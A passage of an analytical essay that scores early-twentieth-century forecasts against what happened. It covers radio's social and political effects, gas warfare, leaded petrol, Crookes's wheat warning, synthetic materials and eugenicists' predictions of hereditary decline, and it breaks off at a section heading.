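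Most of the entries describe effects that had already begun, so we judged each one by whether the effect lasted or grew. We chose ten entries by taking every fifteenth, starting with number 10, so that their accuracy did not affect the selection.

| No. | Effect listed in 1933 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard diction, fewer dialects | Many regional words faded, but linguists found some American city accents growing further apart | Mostly wrong |
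| 25 | Slightly more dancing at small gatherings | No useful records | Can't be scored |
| 40 | Slightly higher textbook sales | School enrolment grew too, which hides any effect of radio | Can't be scored |
| 55 | Farmers learn more about farming methods | Stations broadcast farm advice for decades | Right |
| 70 | Listeners confide in radio preachers by letter | The most popular received tens of thousands of letters a week, many about politics | Mostly right |
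| 85 | Jobs for 200,000 people | A figure for the time, not a forecast | Can't be scored |
| 100 | Executives use radio appeals to press legislatures | President Roosevelt began his Fireside Chats two months later | Right |
| 115 | Help in raising campaign funds | Speakers did raise money, but airtime became a major expense | Partly right |
| 130 | Clocks set automatically by radio | Common by the 1990s | Right |
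| 145 | Submarine detection | In the Second World War the Allies used radar and traced submarines' radio messages | Right |

Five of the seven scorable entries were right or mostly right. Including the one about campaign funds makes six, or 86%, slightly better than Wells did in Crabtree's generous count.

The score is less impressive than it looks. Stations were already broadcasting farm advice in 1933, so simply predicting that existing uses of radio would continue would have got several of these entries right. Ogburn and Gilfillan also rarely estimated how large an effect would be. They listed a possible rise in textbook sales alongside a president's power over Congress without saying which mattered more. Roosevelt's broadcasts did influence some listeners. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, found that spending on durable goods rose more in cities with greater exposure to one of his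 1935 talks. A reader of the list could not have known whether to expect an effect this large or a trivial one.

Without probabilities, the list can't be tested for calibration either. Some entries also describe opposing effects. According to number 104, radio had spread rumours and nationalist propaganda, but according to number 136, it perhaps hampered rumour. Number 101 lists radio as a democratising influence, while number 8 mentions censorship that would reduce variety. All four could be true in different places, but a planner who wanted to know whether radio would strengthen or weaken democracy would have found support for either answer.

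A list like this is a better test of which effects the report covered and which it missed. The 25 entries on government and politics cover copyright, lobbying, campaign costs and nominating conventions. The report came out in the month Hitler became chancellor, but none of these entries describes a government taking over all the transmitters to keep itself in power.

### Cantril and Allport's experiments

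Two years later the psychologists Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport tried to measure radio's effects in *The Psychology of Radio* (1935). They argued in the preface that nobody should judge social psychology any longer by "the mere plausibility of its pronouncements". They wrote for the general public as well as for psychologists, and Pandora (1998), in *Mapping the New Mental World Created by Radio*, says they also wanted to draw attention to the political and economic setting of broadcasting.

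Their experiments mostly compared ways of presenting the same material. Frank Stanton, a radio researcher who later became president of CBS, summarised the results in an article that Lichty and Topping reprint. He reported that speakers should say between 115 and 160 words a minute, and that short sentences helped listeners remember factual material but made little difference when the material was interesting. Cantril and Allport's book also includes experiments by a colleague, Carver, in which people remembered simple and familiar material better when they heard it than when they read it. They were also more suggestible when listening. Reading seemed to help them understand the material, make distinctions and criticise it.

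If these results held outside the laboratory, they weakened the case for the wireless university and meant that radio would be useful to propagandists. Another psychologist, Wilke, found something similar when he presented propaganda in different forms and then measured people's opinions. A speaker in the room influenced them most, followed by a voice without a visible speaker, and then print. A forecaster in 1935 therefore had some evidence that radio would be better at persuading people than at teaching them.

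The laboratory experiment was not strong evidence, because its subjects had little to do but pay attention. At home people ate, ironed and read while the radio was on. Stanton described a small study in which researchers secretly attached recorders to household sets, then asked the listeners the next day what they had heard. The listeners could account for only 31% of the programme time. Even with a list of the previous day's programmes in front of them, they identified just 59%. A laboratory experiment also could not show how years of broadcasting would affect an election, when opponents could reply and neighbours could argue.

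Researchers went on studying listeners, and *Radio Research 1941* (1941), from Columbia University's Office of Radio Research, collected six of their studies. To find out how radio affected a whole society, though, they needed to compare similar places with and without it. Economists worked out how to do this about sixty years later.

### Relief money and children's names

The first of these comparisons concerned democracy. Between 1933 and 1935 the Federal Emergency Relief Administration distributed $3.6 billion to the unemployed and the poor, and state governors decided how much went to each county. Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, reasoned that governors would favour voters who were likely to hear about the relief spending. Radio ownership then ranged from 63% of households in New Jersey to 5% in Mississippi.

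The 1999 version of the study covers about 3,000 counties. After allowing for income, unemployment, race, education and other differences, Strömberg found that each additional percentage point in the share of households with radios was associated with 0.62% more relief spending. The estimate implies that a county with 40% ownership would receive about 6% more relief money than a similar county in the same state with 30%. Higher turnout accounted for only a small part of the effect, and most of it came from voters being better able to reward or punish a governor.

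Counties where more people bought radios may have differed in ways the census did not record. Strömberg dealt with this partly by using differences in how well the ground carried radio waves, which governors had no reason to consider, and still found a large effect. The people who expected radio to make governments more responsive were therefore partly right. But in Strömberg's account governors were dividing a fixed sum, so counties with many listeners gained at the expense of counties with few. Radio thus made some citizens more powerful than others, at least until nearly everyone had a set. Counties with more illiterate people also received less, by about 2% for each additional percentage point of illiteracy.

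Russo tested the forecast of a common national culture by studying children's names. He calculated which towns could receive national network stations between 1924 and 1940, and used changes in the reception of distant stations to separate radio's effect from local trends. After gaining access to a network, foreign-born parents were 6% more likely to give their sons names popular among native-born white Americans. Black families also became more likely to choose such names. Network access made immigrant children's names more distinctively "white" by about as much as eight to ten more years in the United States did.

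Local stations outside the networks used the same technology but had little or no effect. The influence came from hearing the same programmes as the rest of the country. Frost's forecast therefore holds up fairly well for names but less well for accents, which many people had also expected radio to make uniform. Parents can copy a name after hearing it once, but children seem to learn how to speak mainly from the people they talk to.

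### Who controlled the transmitter

The strongest evidence about propaganda comes from Germany, where control of radio changed hands within a few years. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares the Nazi vote in areas with better and worse reception. While the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its own side, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations switched to Nazi propaganda, and radio increased the Nazi vote in that March's election.

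The Nazi takeover of German radio may be the best natural test of whether radio itself favours democracy or dictatorship, because control of the stations changed while the technology and most of the audience stayed the same. But it doesn't show that radio decided the outcome. The Nazis rose from under 3% of the vote in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932 while their opponents ran the stations. They won about 44% in March 1933 with the help of radio, police powers and violence.

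Listeners' responses to propaganda also depended on local history. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts later encouraged people to denounce Jews, most of all in places with a long history of anti-Semitism. Where there was little such history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect.

In the United States, a single private broadcaster could have measurable influence. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had about 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s. He supported Roosevelt at first, then turned against him and called him a puppet of bankers and communists. The economist Tianyi Wang studied how Coughlin's broadcasts affected the 1936 election in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021).

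Wang calculated how strong Coughlin's signal would have been in each county over open ground, then compared counties where that strength was equal but hills and mountains weakened the signal by different amounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the typical difference between a county and the average, reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote by about two percentage points. Exposure to stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. Counties that received him better were also more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund.

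Other studies also show that radio's effects depended on the broadcaster. Gehlbach's *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* reports a working paper that linked a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength to about 40% more arrests. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used monthly changes in sunspots, which affect long-distance reception, to show that BBC broadcasts strengthened armed resistance to the Nazis and Fascists in occupied Italy.

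Listening to a neighbouring country's radio does not necessarily make people friendlier towards it. After the wars in Yugoslavia, many Croats near the border could pick up Serbian public radio, which was aimed at Serbs. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues found that Croatian villages with good reception gave more votes to extreme nationalists. Marconi and others who expected radio to bring peace had assumed that contact would bring understanding, but people who had recently been at war could hear the other side's programmes as a provocation.

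Johnson identified the right issue in 1926, when he asked who would operate the stations. Two years earlier, Russell had warned more generally that powerful groups would take over new inventions. Cantril and Allport discussed radio ownership in their book, and American educators campaigned against commercial control. The educators' warnings were self-interested, since they wanted channels for themselves, but they were right that advertisers would dominate American broadcasting. None of these people needed much technical knowledge, because they had seen what owners did with newspapers and assumed that radio would be similar.

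Their forecasts were less accurate about how much power the operators would have. Johnson's phrase "at the mercy of" doesn't fit the 1936 election, in which Roosevelt won about 61% of the vote even though Coughlin and most newspapers opposed him. Coughlin also overestimated his own influence. That year he promised to stop broadcasting if he didn't deliver nine million votes for William Lemke, the presidential candidate he supported. Lemke got fewer than 900,000, and Coughlin left the air that November but returned in January.

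## Chemistry: gas war, leaded petrol, food and synthetic materials

Forecasts about new chemicals were harder to check than forecasts about radio, which anyone could test by switching on a set. Some chemicals' effects took decades to appear, and others would appear only in another war. Forecasters therefore argued a good deal about what would count as evidence.

### Gas attacks on cities

Between the wars many people expected bombers to drop poison gas on cities, and British officials planned for it. According to *The Expected Attack*, the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed in 1938 that gas might make up a quarter of the bomb load. The department called the use of gas "problematical", and expected more high explosive if the enemy did not use it. Manufacturers had made 19.5 million filter containers for gas masks by the end of 1937, and the government had issued about 38 million masks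 when war broke out.

Officials also had reasons to stress gas that had little to do with how likely a gas attack was. In the mid-1930s they could offer people masks against gas but little protection against explosives, and they saw no point in alarming the public about explosives. Five of the department's eight handbooks and memoranda of 1935–36 dealt with gas, but that emphasis is a poor guide to what officials expected.

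Haldane (1925) argued in *Callinicus* that the public had misjudged gas and that it was less cruel than shells. He had breathed chlorine himself to test masks in 1915, and a British bomb had later wounded him severely. He wrote that mustard gas had caused 150,000 casualties in the British army but that fewer than one in forty of them died, compared with one in three shell casualties. This comparison depends heavily on masks. By his own account, the first gas clouds of 1915 caught soldiers without proper protection, and at least a quarter of the casualties died.

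Haldane then estimated roughly what a gas attack would do to London. In March 1918 the Germans had fired 150,000 mustard gas shells into an area about the size of central London, causing 4,500 casualties and 50 deaths. He guessed that if Londoners had masks, the same bombardment might cause ten times as many casualties, which at the same death rate would mean about 500 deaths. He thought the same number of explosive shells would kill tens of thousands. He also described an alarming estimate in which someone had misplaced a decimal point in a length and then cubed it, which made ten aeroplanes seem able to do the work of ten thousand.

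His conclusion that explosives and fire threatened a city more than gas did was one of the better military forecasts of the 1920s. It went somewhat against his interests, since he admitted that biochemists like himself would become important if gas warfare returned. His other forecasts in the book were worse. He expected armies to use mustard gas to advance two or three miles a day, which did not happen in the Second World War. He was sure that a gas raid would cause "a first-class panic". He also repeated his doubts about nuclear energy and expected holidays on the Moon to come first.

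Haldane also dismissed a wartime prediction that mustard gas would give its victims cancer, because by 1925 it had not. Seven or eight years was too short a time to tell, and later studies of workers who had made the gas found that it does cause cancer.

Nobody dropped gas on British cities, and historians have given several explanations. One is deterrence. Both sides had gas and aircraft to deliver it, and in 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to retaliate if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Another is that masks had made an attack less worthwhile. A third is Haldane's argument that explosives did more damage to a city.

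Italy's war in Ethiopia and Japan's in China help a little in choosing between these explanations. Both countries used gas against people who mostly had no masks and could not retaliate with gas. Armies found gas useful against helpless victims, so a lack of usefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation for restraint elsewhere. But these cases do not show whether deterrence or protection mattered more, since the victims had neither. Germany's restraint in 1945, when it was losing and Allied bombers could have retaliated on an enormous scale, perhaps fits deterrence best.

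If the masks helped to prevent an attack, the forecast of gas raids was wrong partly because people acted on it. Haldane had called an unprotected London "a standing temptation" to an enemy. No British city went without masks, so there is no way to test whether they had this effect.

### The 1925 dispute over leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking, which lets manufacturers build more powerful and economical ones. Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors discovered this in the early 1920s, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died from handling the additive and 35 more fell seriously ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. In May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive for General Motors and its partners, suspended sales, and the Surgeon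 General called a conference in Washington.

According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, the Surgeon General asked DuPont in 1922 how leaded petrol would affect the public. Midgley replied that nobody had collected any experimental data. The companies were nevertheless confident in their forecast that the average street would be "so free from lead that it will be impossible to detect it".

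In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson estimated that exhaust gas would contain about 1 milligram of lead for every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide made up about one part in 10,000 of the air in New York's streets. A man who breathed 4,000 litres of that air in ten hours would therefore take in 0.4 litres of carbon monoxide and half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning eventually.

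Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's top experts on lead, knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even in factories with careful employers and doctors. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of it a year. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he thought the companies should first prove that it would not.

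Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, thought the companies should stop only if someone proved the fuel was harmful. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and said fears and possibilities could not decide the matter. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, industry executives falsely claimed there was no alternative. Charles Kettering, Ethyl's president, had told the conference that alcohol also allowed high compression without knocking.

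Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's scientific consultant, promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, distribution would stop "from that moment". His own evidence of safety was weak. He had put leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs and compared them with untreated ones, but both groups contained about the same amount of lead because dust from returned cans of the additive had contaminated the room. Kehoe admitted that this spoiled the measurement, but still thought it significant that the animals seemed healthy. Henderson drew the opposite conclusion, because the untreated animals had absorbed lead merely by living near it.

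The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of seven scientists, who had about seven months and examined 252 men in Ohio, some of whom had driven on leaded petrol for two years. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel at present, provided that regulations controlled its use. They warned that longer experience might show that even the slight storage of lead they had observed caused chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Instead, as Rosner and Markowitz show, Ethyl paid for the later studies and its own scientists carried them out.

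### What happened to people's blood

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered American refiners to start reducing the lead in petrol. Despite Kehoe's promise that it would stop immediately, Ethyl went to court to block the order and lost. Health was only one reason for the change, because car makers were also fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) puts worldwide emissions from the fuel at more than nine million tonnes. At the rate Aub had calculated for the United States, emitting that much lead would have taken nearly two centuries.

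The median level of lead in the blood of American children aged one to five fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 3.5 by 1988–91 and 0.7 by 2015–16, according to the EPA's *America's Children and the Environment* (2019). The EPA (2023) reported a median of 0.6 for 2017–20. The median in the late 1970s was more than four times the current American threshold for concern, which is 3.5.

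Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and other products in those years, so petrol does not explain the whole fall. The University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair* reports that lead fell about a hundredfold in hair from 48 people from Utah, including old locks kept in family scrapbooks. But most of the local smelters had closed by the 1970s, which must have helped. Chen and colleagues have better evidence about the cause, citing early American research that linked lead in the air directly to lead in the blood. They say studies elsewhere confirmed the link.

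The harm was probably very large. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* reports an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points because of leaded petrol, or between two and three points per person. The estimate depends on a model of how lead affects intelligence, so it is less certain than the blood measurements.

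Henderson was right that leaded petrol was dangerous, but he probably overestimated how much lead people would breathe. His calculation implies about 125 micrograms of lead in each cubic metre of street air. Chen and colleagues report levels above 1 microgram for major cities in the leaded-petrol era, so his figure was probably too high by a factor of ten or more, even allowing for heavier pollution on busy streets. His conclusion was still correct because lead does harm at much lower doses than doctors recognised in 1925. He was also calculating for grown men breathing street air, whereas children swallow lead in dust and soil and absorb a larger share of it than adults do.

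His forecast of how society would react was better, and it fairly describes the next fifty years. In a warning that Rosner and Markowitz quote, he said that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the danger.

| Forecaster in the 1920s | Employer or interest | Forecast or judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
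| General Motors and DuPont | Owned and made the additive | Nobody will be able to detect lead in the average street | Wrong |
| Emery Hayhurst | Ohio health department, and secretly a consultant to Ethyl | "Complete safety" for the public | Wrong |
| Henry Vaughan | President of the American Public Health Association | City statistics give no reason for a ban | True of the statistics, but a poor guide to later harm |
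| The Surgeon General's committee | Appointed by the government | No grounds for a ban yet; longer use may show chronic harm | The warning was right |
| Yandell Henderson | Yale, and an adviser to a workers' health group | Slow poisoning that people notice too late | Right, but the dose was too high |
| Alice Hamilton | Harvard | Nobody can make leaded petrol safe | Right |

Leaded petrol is the clearest case in the period of experts' errors being linked to where they worked. The companies also had some control over the evidence. Rosner and Markowitz found that when General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to study exhaust fumes, the contract came to require the bureau to get Ethyl's approval before publishing anything.

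Money seems to have affected what people said in public more than what they believed. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who did a study for Ethyl, wrote privately that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". Hayhurst told a colleague he agreed that lead had no business in the human body, but feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions. Their letters were better forecasts than their published work.

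But independence from the companies did not guarantee accuracy. According to Rosner and Markowitz, most public health professionals disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton and wanted definite proof of harm before a ban. Historians also remember this dispute partly because the critics turned out to be right. In the same period, campaigners warned that aluminium saucepans caused cancer, and hardly anyone now writes about that warning.

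Kehoe had found lead in men with no known exposure and treated it as normal. From the 1960s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who worked outside the industry, showed that these "normal" levels were the result of industrial pollution. Caltech Magazine's *This Caltech Scientist's Legacy Is a Less Toxic World* quotes an account of how his career suffered because he opposed powerful industry lobbies.

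### William Crookes and the wheat shortage

In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science that "all civilised nations" might run short of food. According to a review in *Nature* of *The Wheat Problem*, the book he made from the speech, Crookes reasoned that the number of wheat eaters had grown from about 370 million in 1870 to over 500 million, while land suitable for wheat was limited. If their number kept growing at that rate, he expected a serious shortage by 1931.

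Crookes also proposed a solution, which was to use nitrogen from the air. Wheat needs nitrogen, and farmers were getting some of it from nitrate deposits in Chile that would eventually run out. The air is mostly nitrogen, but wheat cannot use it in that form. If chemists could "fix" it, meaning turn it into a usable compound, farmers could grow more wheat on the same land.

Chemists did learn to fix nitrogen. Hydro's *1900*, the Norwegian company's account of its origins, treats the speech as background to the search for a cheap process. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch adapted the method for industrial production. Their first factory opened in 1913. About half of the world's people now eat food that depends on this process.

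Crookes's warning prevented the famine he predicted only if people with the means to act believed it, and if what they then did was what prevented the famine. There is some evidence that people acted on it. An early article, *Bread Supplied from the Atmosphere*, describes scientists all over the world as "spurred on by the timely warning" to develop artificial sources of nitrogen. But manufacturers also wanted a substitute for Chilean nitrate because nitrate was valuable, and armies needed it for explosives. Much of Haber and Bosch's early output went into German shells.

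The evidence that synthetic nitrogen prevented a shortage in 1931 is weaker. Wheat was so plentiful that year that American farmers got only about 39 cents a bushel, compared with around a dollar in the late 1920s, although the Depression caused part of the fall. American yields per acre were about the same as in 1900, so fertiliser can't have been the main reason wheat was plentiful. Farmers had ploughed more land. Canada's wheat acreage alone grew from about 4 million in 1901 to about 26 million in 1931.

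The Spectator (1900) had predicted something like this. Its reviewer thought Crookes underrated North Africa, where farmers would switch from cotton and wine to wheat as soon as the price rose. The reviewer was wrong about the continent but understood that expected scarcity raises prices and that farmers respond. Crookes had extrapolated population growth but treated the supply of land as nearly fixed.

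Crookes was therefore wrong about 1931, mostly for reasons unrelated to his warning, but he was right that a much larger population would eventually need nitrogen from the air. His forecast stayed in use for a long time. The third edition of *The Wheat Problem* (1917) added a chapter updating his statistics, which was more checking than most forecasts of the period received.

We can judge Henderson's warning more confidently than Crookes's. The authorities largely ignored Henderson, so the next fifty years showed what happened without the action he wanted. Chemists did much of what Crookes had asked, so we can't see what would have happened if they hadn't.

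### Rubber, plastics and crops for industry

Forecasts that chemists would find substitutes for natural products were mostly right. The 1937 federal committee's list, for example, included synthetic rubber and plastics. But synthetic rubber did not fully replace natural rubber, which still supplies nearly half of world demand.

Forecasters were worse at predicting where the raw materials would come from. In 1935 Henry Ford hosted a conference at Dearborn, Michigan, for a movement called chemurgy. Its supporters expected factories to make fuel, fabrics and plastics from farm crops, which would use up the surpluses that were ruining American farmers. In 1941 Ford exhibited a car with plastic body panels that he said contained soya beans. The American government used grain alcohol to make much of its early wartime synthetic rubber, but oil was cheaper. Manufacturers now make nearly all plastics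 from oil and gas, and about 1% or less from plants.

Fuel was the exception, though it took seventy years. More than a third of the American maize crop now goes to ethanol factories, mainly because Congress passed laws in 2005 and 2007 that required refiners to use biofuel. Ethanol also helps prevent knocking, as tetraethyl lead once did. The chemurgists were right that crops could supply motor fuel, but its widespread use depended more on legislation than on chemistry.

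Hardly anyone forecast the pollution that these materials would cause. In their 1941 book *Plastics*, the British chemists Victor Yarsley and Edward Couzens imagined a "Plastic Man" who would live among bright, clean surfaces that neither moths nor rust could damage. They were largely right about the surfaces, but the durability they admired also makes plastic persist after people throw it away. The world now makes over 400 million tonnes of plastic a year and has recycled less than a tenth of its plastic waste. Nitrogen fertiliser also pollutes, because rain washes some of it into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen.

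The damage done by chlorofluorocarbons was much harder to foresee than the damage done by lead, which scientists had long known was a poison. Around 1930 Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol, helped to introduce chlorofluorocarbons as safe gases for refrigerators. He breathed one in and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable, and he was right about both. Scientists at the time knew too little about the ozone layer to predict that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out only in 1974.

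Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, was one of the few people to forecast a global effect of pollution. In 1938 he calculated that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the Earth. He expected the warming to be beneficial because it would help farmers in the north and hold back the glaciers.

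## Eugenics: forecasts of hereditary decline and what later measurements showed

Many scientists of the period also expected average human ability to decline. In Britain, the United States and elsewhere, poorer and less educated parents had more children than professional parents. These scientists believed that the poorer parents were less able on average, and reasoned that if children largely inherited their ability, the average would fall with each generation. This was the central forecast of eugenics, and eugenicists wanted governments to prevent the decline by influencing who had children.

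The forecast is easier to check than most because some eugenicists gave numerical estimates and researchers later repeated tests on children of the same age in the same places.

### Who expected a decline and who doubted it

The statistician Karl Pearson made an early version of the forecast in *The Groundwork of Eugenics* (1909). He used tables from New South Wales and Denmark to show that industrial workers raised more children to the age of fifteen than professional people did. He calculated that national ability could fall dramatically within three generations if the faster-growing families were less intelligent. His tables supported the difference in family size, but he assumed the difference in inherited intelligence.

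In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport ran the Eugenics Record Office, which collected family histories. In 1911 he predicted that immigration from south-eastern Europe would quickly make Americans darker, shorter and more prone to violent crime. American men instead grew taller for at least the next half-century. The psychologist Henry Goddard published family trees that seemed to show that "feeble-mindedness" passed from parents to children by simple rules. Doctors at the time gave that label to a wide range of people. *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of the subject by the editor of the *Journal of Heredity*, warned that it "threatens to lower the intellectual level of the whole race".

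Some eugenicists thought this evidence was poor. In *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* (1913), Heron accused Davenport's office of "fallacious methods of reasoning" and of biasing its data by telling field-workers which people to look for. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading geneticists relied for years on Goddard's work, in which later scholars found embellishment and fabrication.

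Ronald Fisher, who developed many of the methods that statisticians still use, was the best-qualified believer in hereditary decline. In the last chapters of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), a founding work of modern evolutionary theory, he argued that civilisations decline because their abler families have too few children.

His critics were also distinguished. Haldane had helped run Oxford University's eugenics society, and the imaginary student in *Daedalus* credits artificial wombs with saving civilisation from this decline. But Haldane wrote in a 1924 essay that nobody could say without investigation how far heredity explained the mental differences between children of different classes. The zoologist Lancelot Hogben argued that the effect of a gene depends on the environment, and called the Eugenics Society a home of "ancestor worship, anti-Semitism, colour prejudice,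 anti-feminism, snobbery". In America the zoologist Herbert Jennings attacked the idea that a single gene determines a human trait. Lionel Penrose, a doctor, studied 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester and reported in 1938 that their disabilities had many causes, some inherited and some not.

Aylward and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to where people had studied. Cambridge geneticists taught that "the creature is not made but born", and Fisher read their books as a student there. Haldane's teachers at Oxford said that every visible trait depends on both heredity and environment. Penrose fits this pattern less well because he studied at Cambridge, though he came to genetics later, through psychology and medicine.

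### Punnett's 8,000 years and Fisher's 17%

A short calculation shows the limits of what sterilisation could achieve. Most geneticists assumed that feeble-mindedness was recessive, meaning that a person has the condition only if they inherit a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. Someone with one faulty copy is a carrier, who seems unaffected but can pass that copy on.

Let *q* be the share of copies of the gene that are faulty. If people choose partners without regard to the condition, a share *q*² of the population has two faulty copies and therefore the condition, and a share 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. If 1 person in 100 has the condition, *q* is 0.1 and 18% of people are carriers.

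If nobody with the condition has children, all the faulty copies in the next generation come from carriers, who pass on the faulty version half the time. The new share of faulty copies is *q*(1 − *q*) divided by 1 − *q*², the share of people without the condition. This simplifies to *q*/(1 + *q*), and repeating the step for *n* generations gives *q*/(1 + *nq*).

| Fall in the condition | Generations needed | Total so far |
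|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 68 | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 216 | 306 |

Progress slows as the condition becomes rarer, because carriers then hold a larger share of the faulty copies of the gene. When 1 person in 100 has the condition, those people hold 10% of the faulty copies. When 1 in 10,000 has it, they hold only 1%, and sterilising all of them leaves the other 99% in carriers, who can still pass them on.

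In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, after consulting the mathematician G. H. Hardy, published a calculation of how long it would take to reduce feeble-mindedness by preventing affected people from having children. He said that going from 3 people in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years". The formula gives nearly 300 generations. Punnett, a committed eugenicist, concluded that eugenicists would also have to find the carriers, about one person in ten on his figures, and stop them from having children. Opponents of sterilisation tended to quote the 8,000-year estimate rather than this conclusion.

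Punnett had asked how long it would take to nearly eliminate the condition. Fisher replied in 1924, using the same arithmetic to ask how much good the first few generations of sterilisation would do. If 1 person in 100 has the condition and none of them has children, *q* falls in one generation from 0.1 to 0.091, and the share of people affected falls from 1% to 0.83%, a drop of 17.4%. After three generations the drop is over 40%. Both answers follow from the formula, but Fisher's depends heavily on the starting figure. If he had started from 3 in 1,000, the first generation's drop would have been about 10%.

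Fisher also disputed Punnett's assumptions. He said that feeble-minded people tended to marry each other, because most of them ended up in the poorest class. This would put more of the faulty copies in people who had the condition and make sterilisation work faster. He added that several genes were probably involved. These were sensible objections to the model, but he relied on Goddard's data for evidence about how the condition clustered in families.

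People who worked in institutions could run a simpler test by checking how many certified people had certified parents. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist, estimated that only about 5% of people certified as mentally deficient did, so sterilising everyone with a certificate could prevent at most about 5% of cases in the next generation. If the recessive model were right and 1 person in 100 had the condition, about 19% of those affected should have had at least one affected parent. The gap could also have arisen because many parents escaped certification, which began only under a 1913 law, or because affected people had fewer children than average. But Tredgold's figure should have made people doubt the model, and they could have collected such figures before anyone did the algebra.

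The Eugenics Society, the main British campaign group, cared more about how the 17% estimate sounded. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the Society's president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for "something technical and rather difficult to understand" to impress doctors. In July 1930 Mallet called the estimate one of the Society's chief weapons. By October, according to Fisher, most of the committee were afraid to mention it because Tredgold had called it an absurdity and other doctors agreed. The Society left it out of the next edition of its pamphlet. Thousands of readers had received the estimate as a forecast, but the Society's general secretary, C. P. Blacker, complained that Fisher now said he had meant only an "academic calculation" to correct the impression left by Punnett's article.

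### Cattell's forecast of 1937

The psychologist Raymond Cattell made a testable numerical forecast of the decline. With the Eugenics Society's support, he gave his own non-verbal intelligence test to 3,700 ten-year-olds in Leicester and rural Devon and asked how many brothers and sisters each child had. The brighter children generally had fewer. He calculated that average intelligence was falling by about three IQ points per generation, or one point every ten years.

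*The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937) predicted, according to T.A.M.'s review, that there would be 30% more mental defectives in the next generation and that half the population would be defective in 300 years. The arithmetic behind the 300-year forecast is right if the trend continued, since a fall of three IQ points per generation would lower the average from 100 to 70 in ten generations, and psychologists set the cutoff for mental deficiency at roughly 70.

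The reviewer also noticed the main weakness in the method, which was that Cattell started from schoolchildren and counted their families, so adults without children could not appear in his survey. If many people with low scores never had children, he would overestimate that group's birth rate. The reviewer thought Cattell had not allowed enough for this, and later evidence supports the objection. When American researchers in the early 1960s also counted people's childless brothers and sisters, the tendency for less intelligent people to have more children largely disappeared.

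Cattell also needed to show that the differences were hereditary. He tested the parents in 100 families, found that clever parents had clever children, and concluded that poverty and poor food made little difference. But parents also raise their children, and those with six have less time and money for each one. His comparison could not separate these influences from heredity.

A 1937 article in The Spectator about the survey listed the expected social consequences. School standards would fall by about six months of learning in a generation, delinquency would keep rising, and many men would stay unemployed because industry could not use so much unskilled labour. The "aggressive and degenerating average" would demand escapist films and novels.

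British unemployment was very low for about 25 years after the war. Recorded crime by young people rose in the long run, but falling intelligence can't have been the reason, because their test scores were rising too. Nobody can test the forecast about novels. The writer also thought that, under existing restrictions on contraceptives, birth control would probably spread no further than enterprising people of average intelligence. Within a few decades people of every class were using it, and the differences in family size that had caused the alarm narrowed considerably.

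Other forecasters treated the decline as established. Fraser Roberts's *Intelligence and Fertility* (1940) put it at about one and a half points per generation and said that the effect, if it continued for long enough, "could only be described as catastrophic". P.M.W.'s *Human Intellect* (1939) told New Zealand newspaper readers that large-scale tests had "determined" a fall of ten points every century, and that in about eight hundred years the average person would be at the level of the highest grade of the feeble-minded. At ten points a century, the average would reach that level in only three to five hundred years. More importantly, researchers had inferred the fall from measured differences in family size, and nobody had measured the fall itself.

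### The Scottish surveys and Cattell's retest

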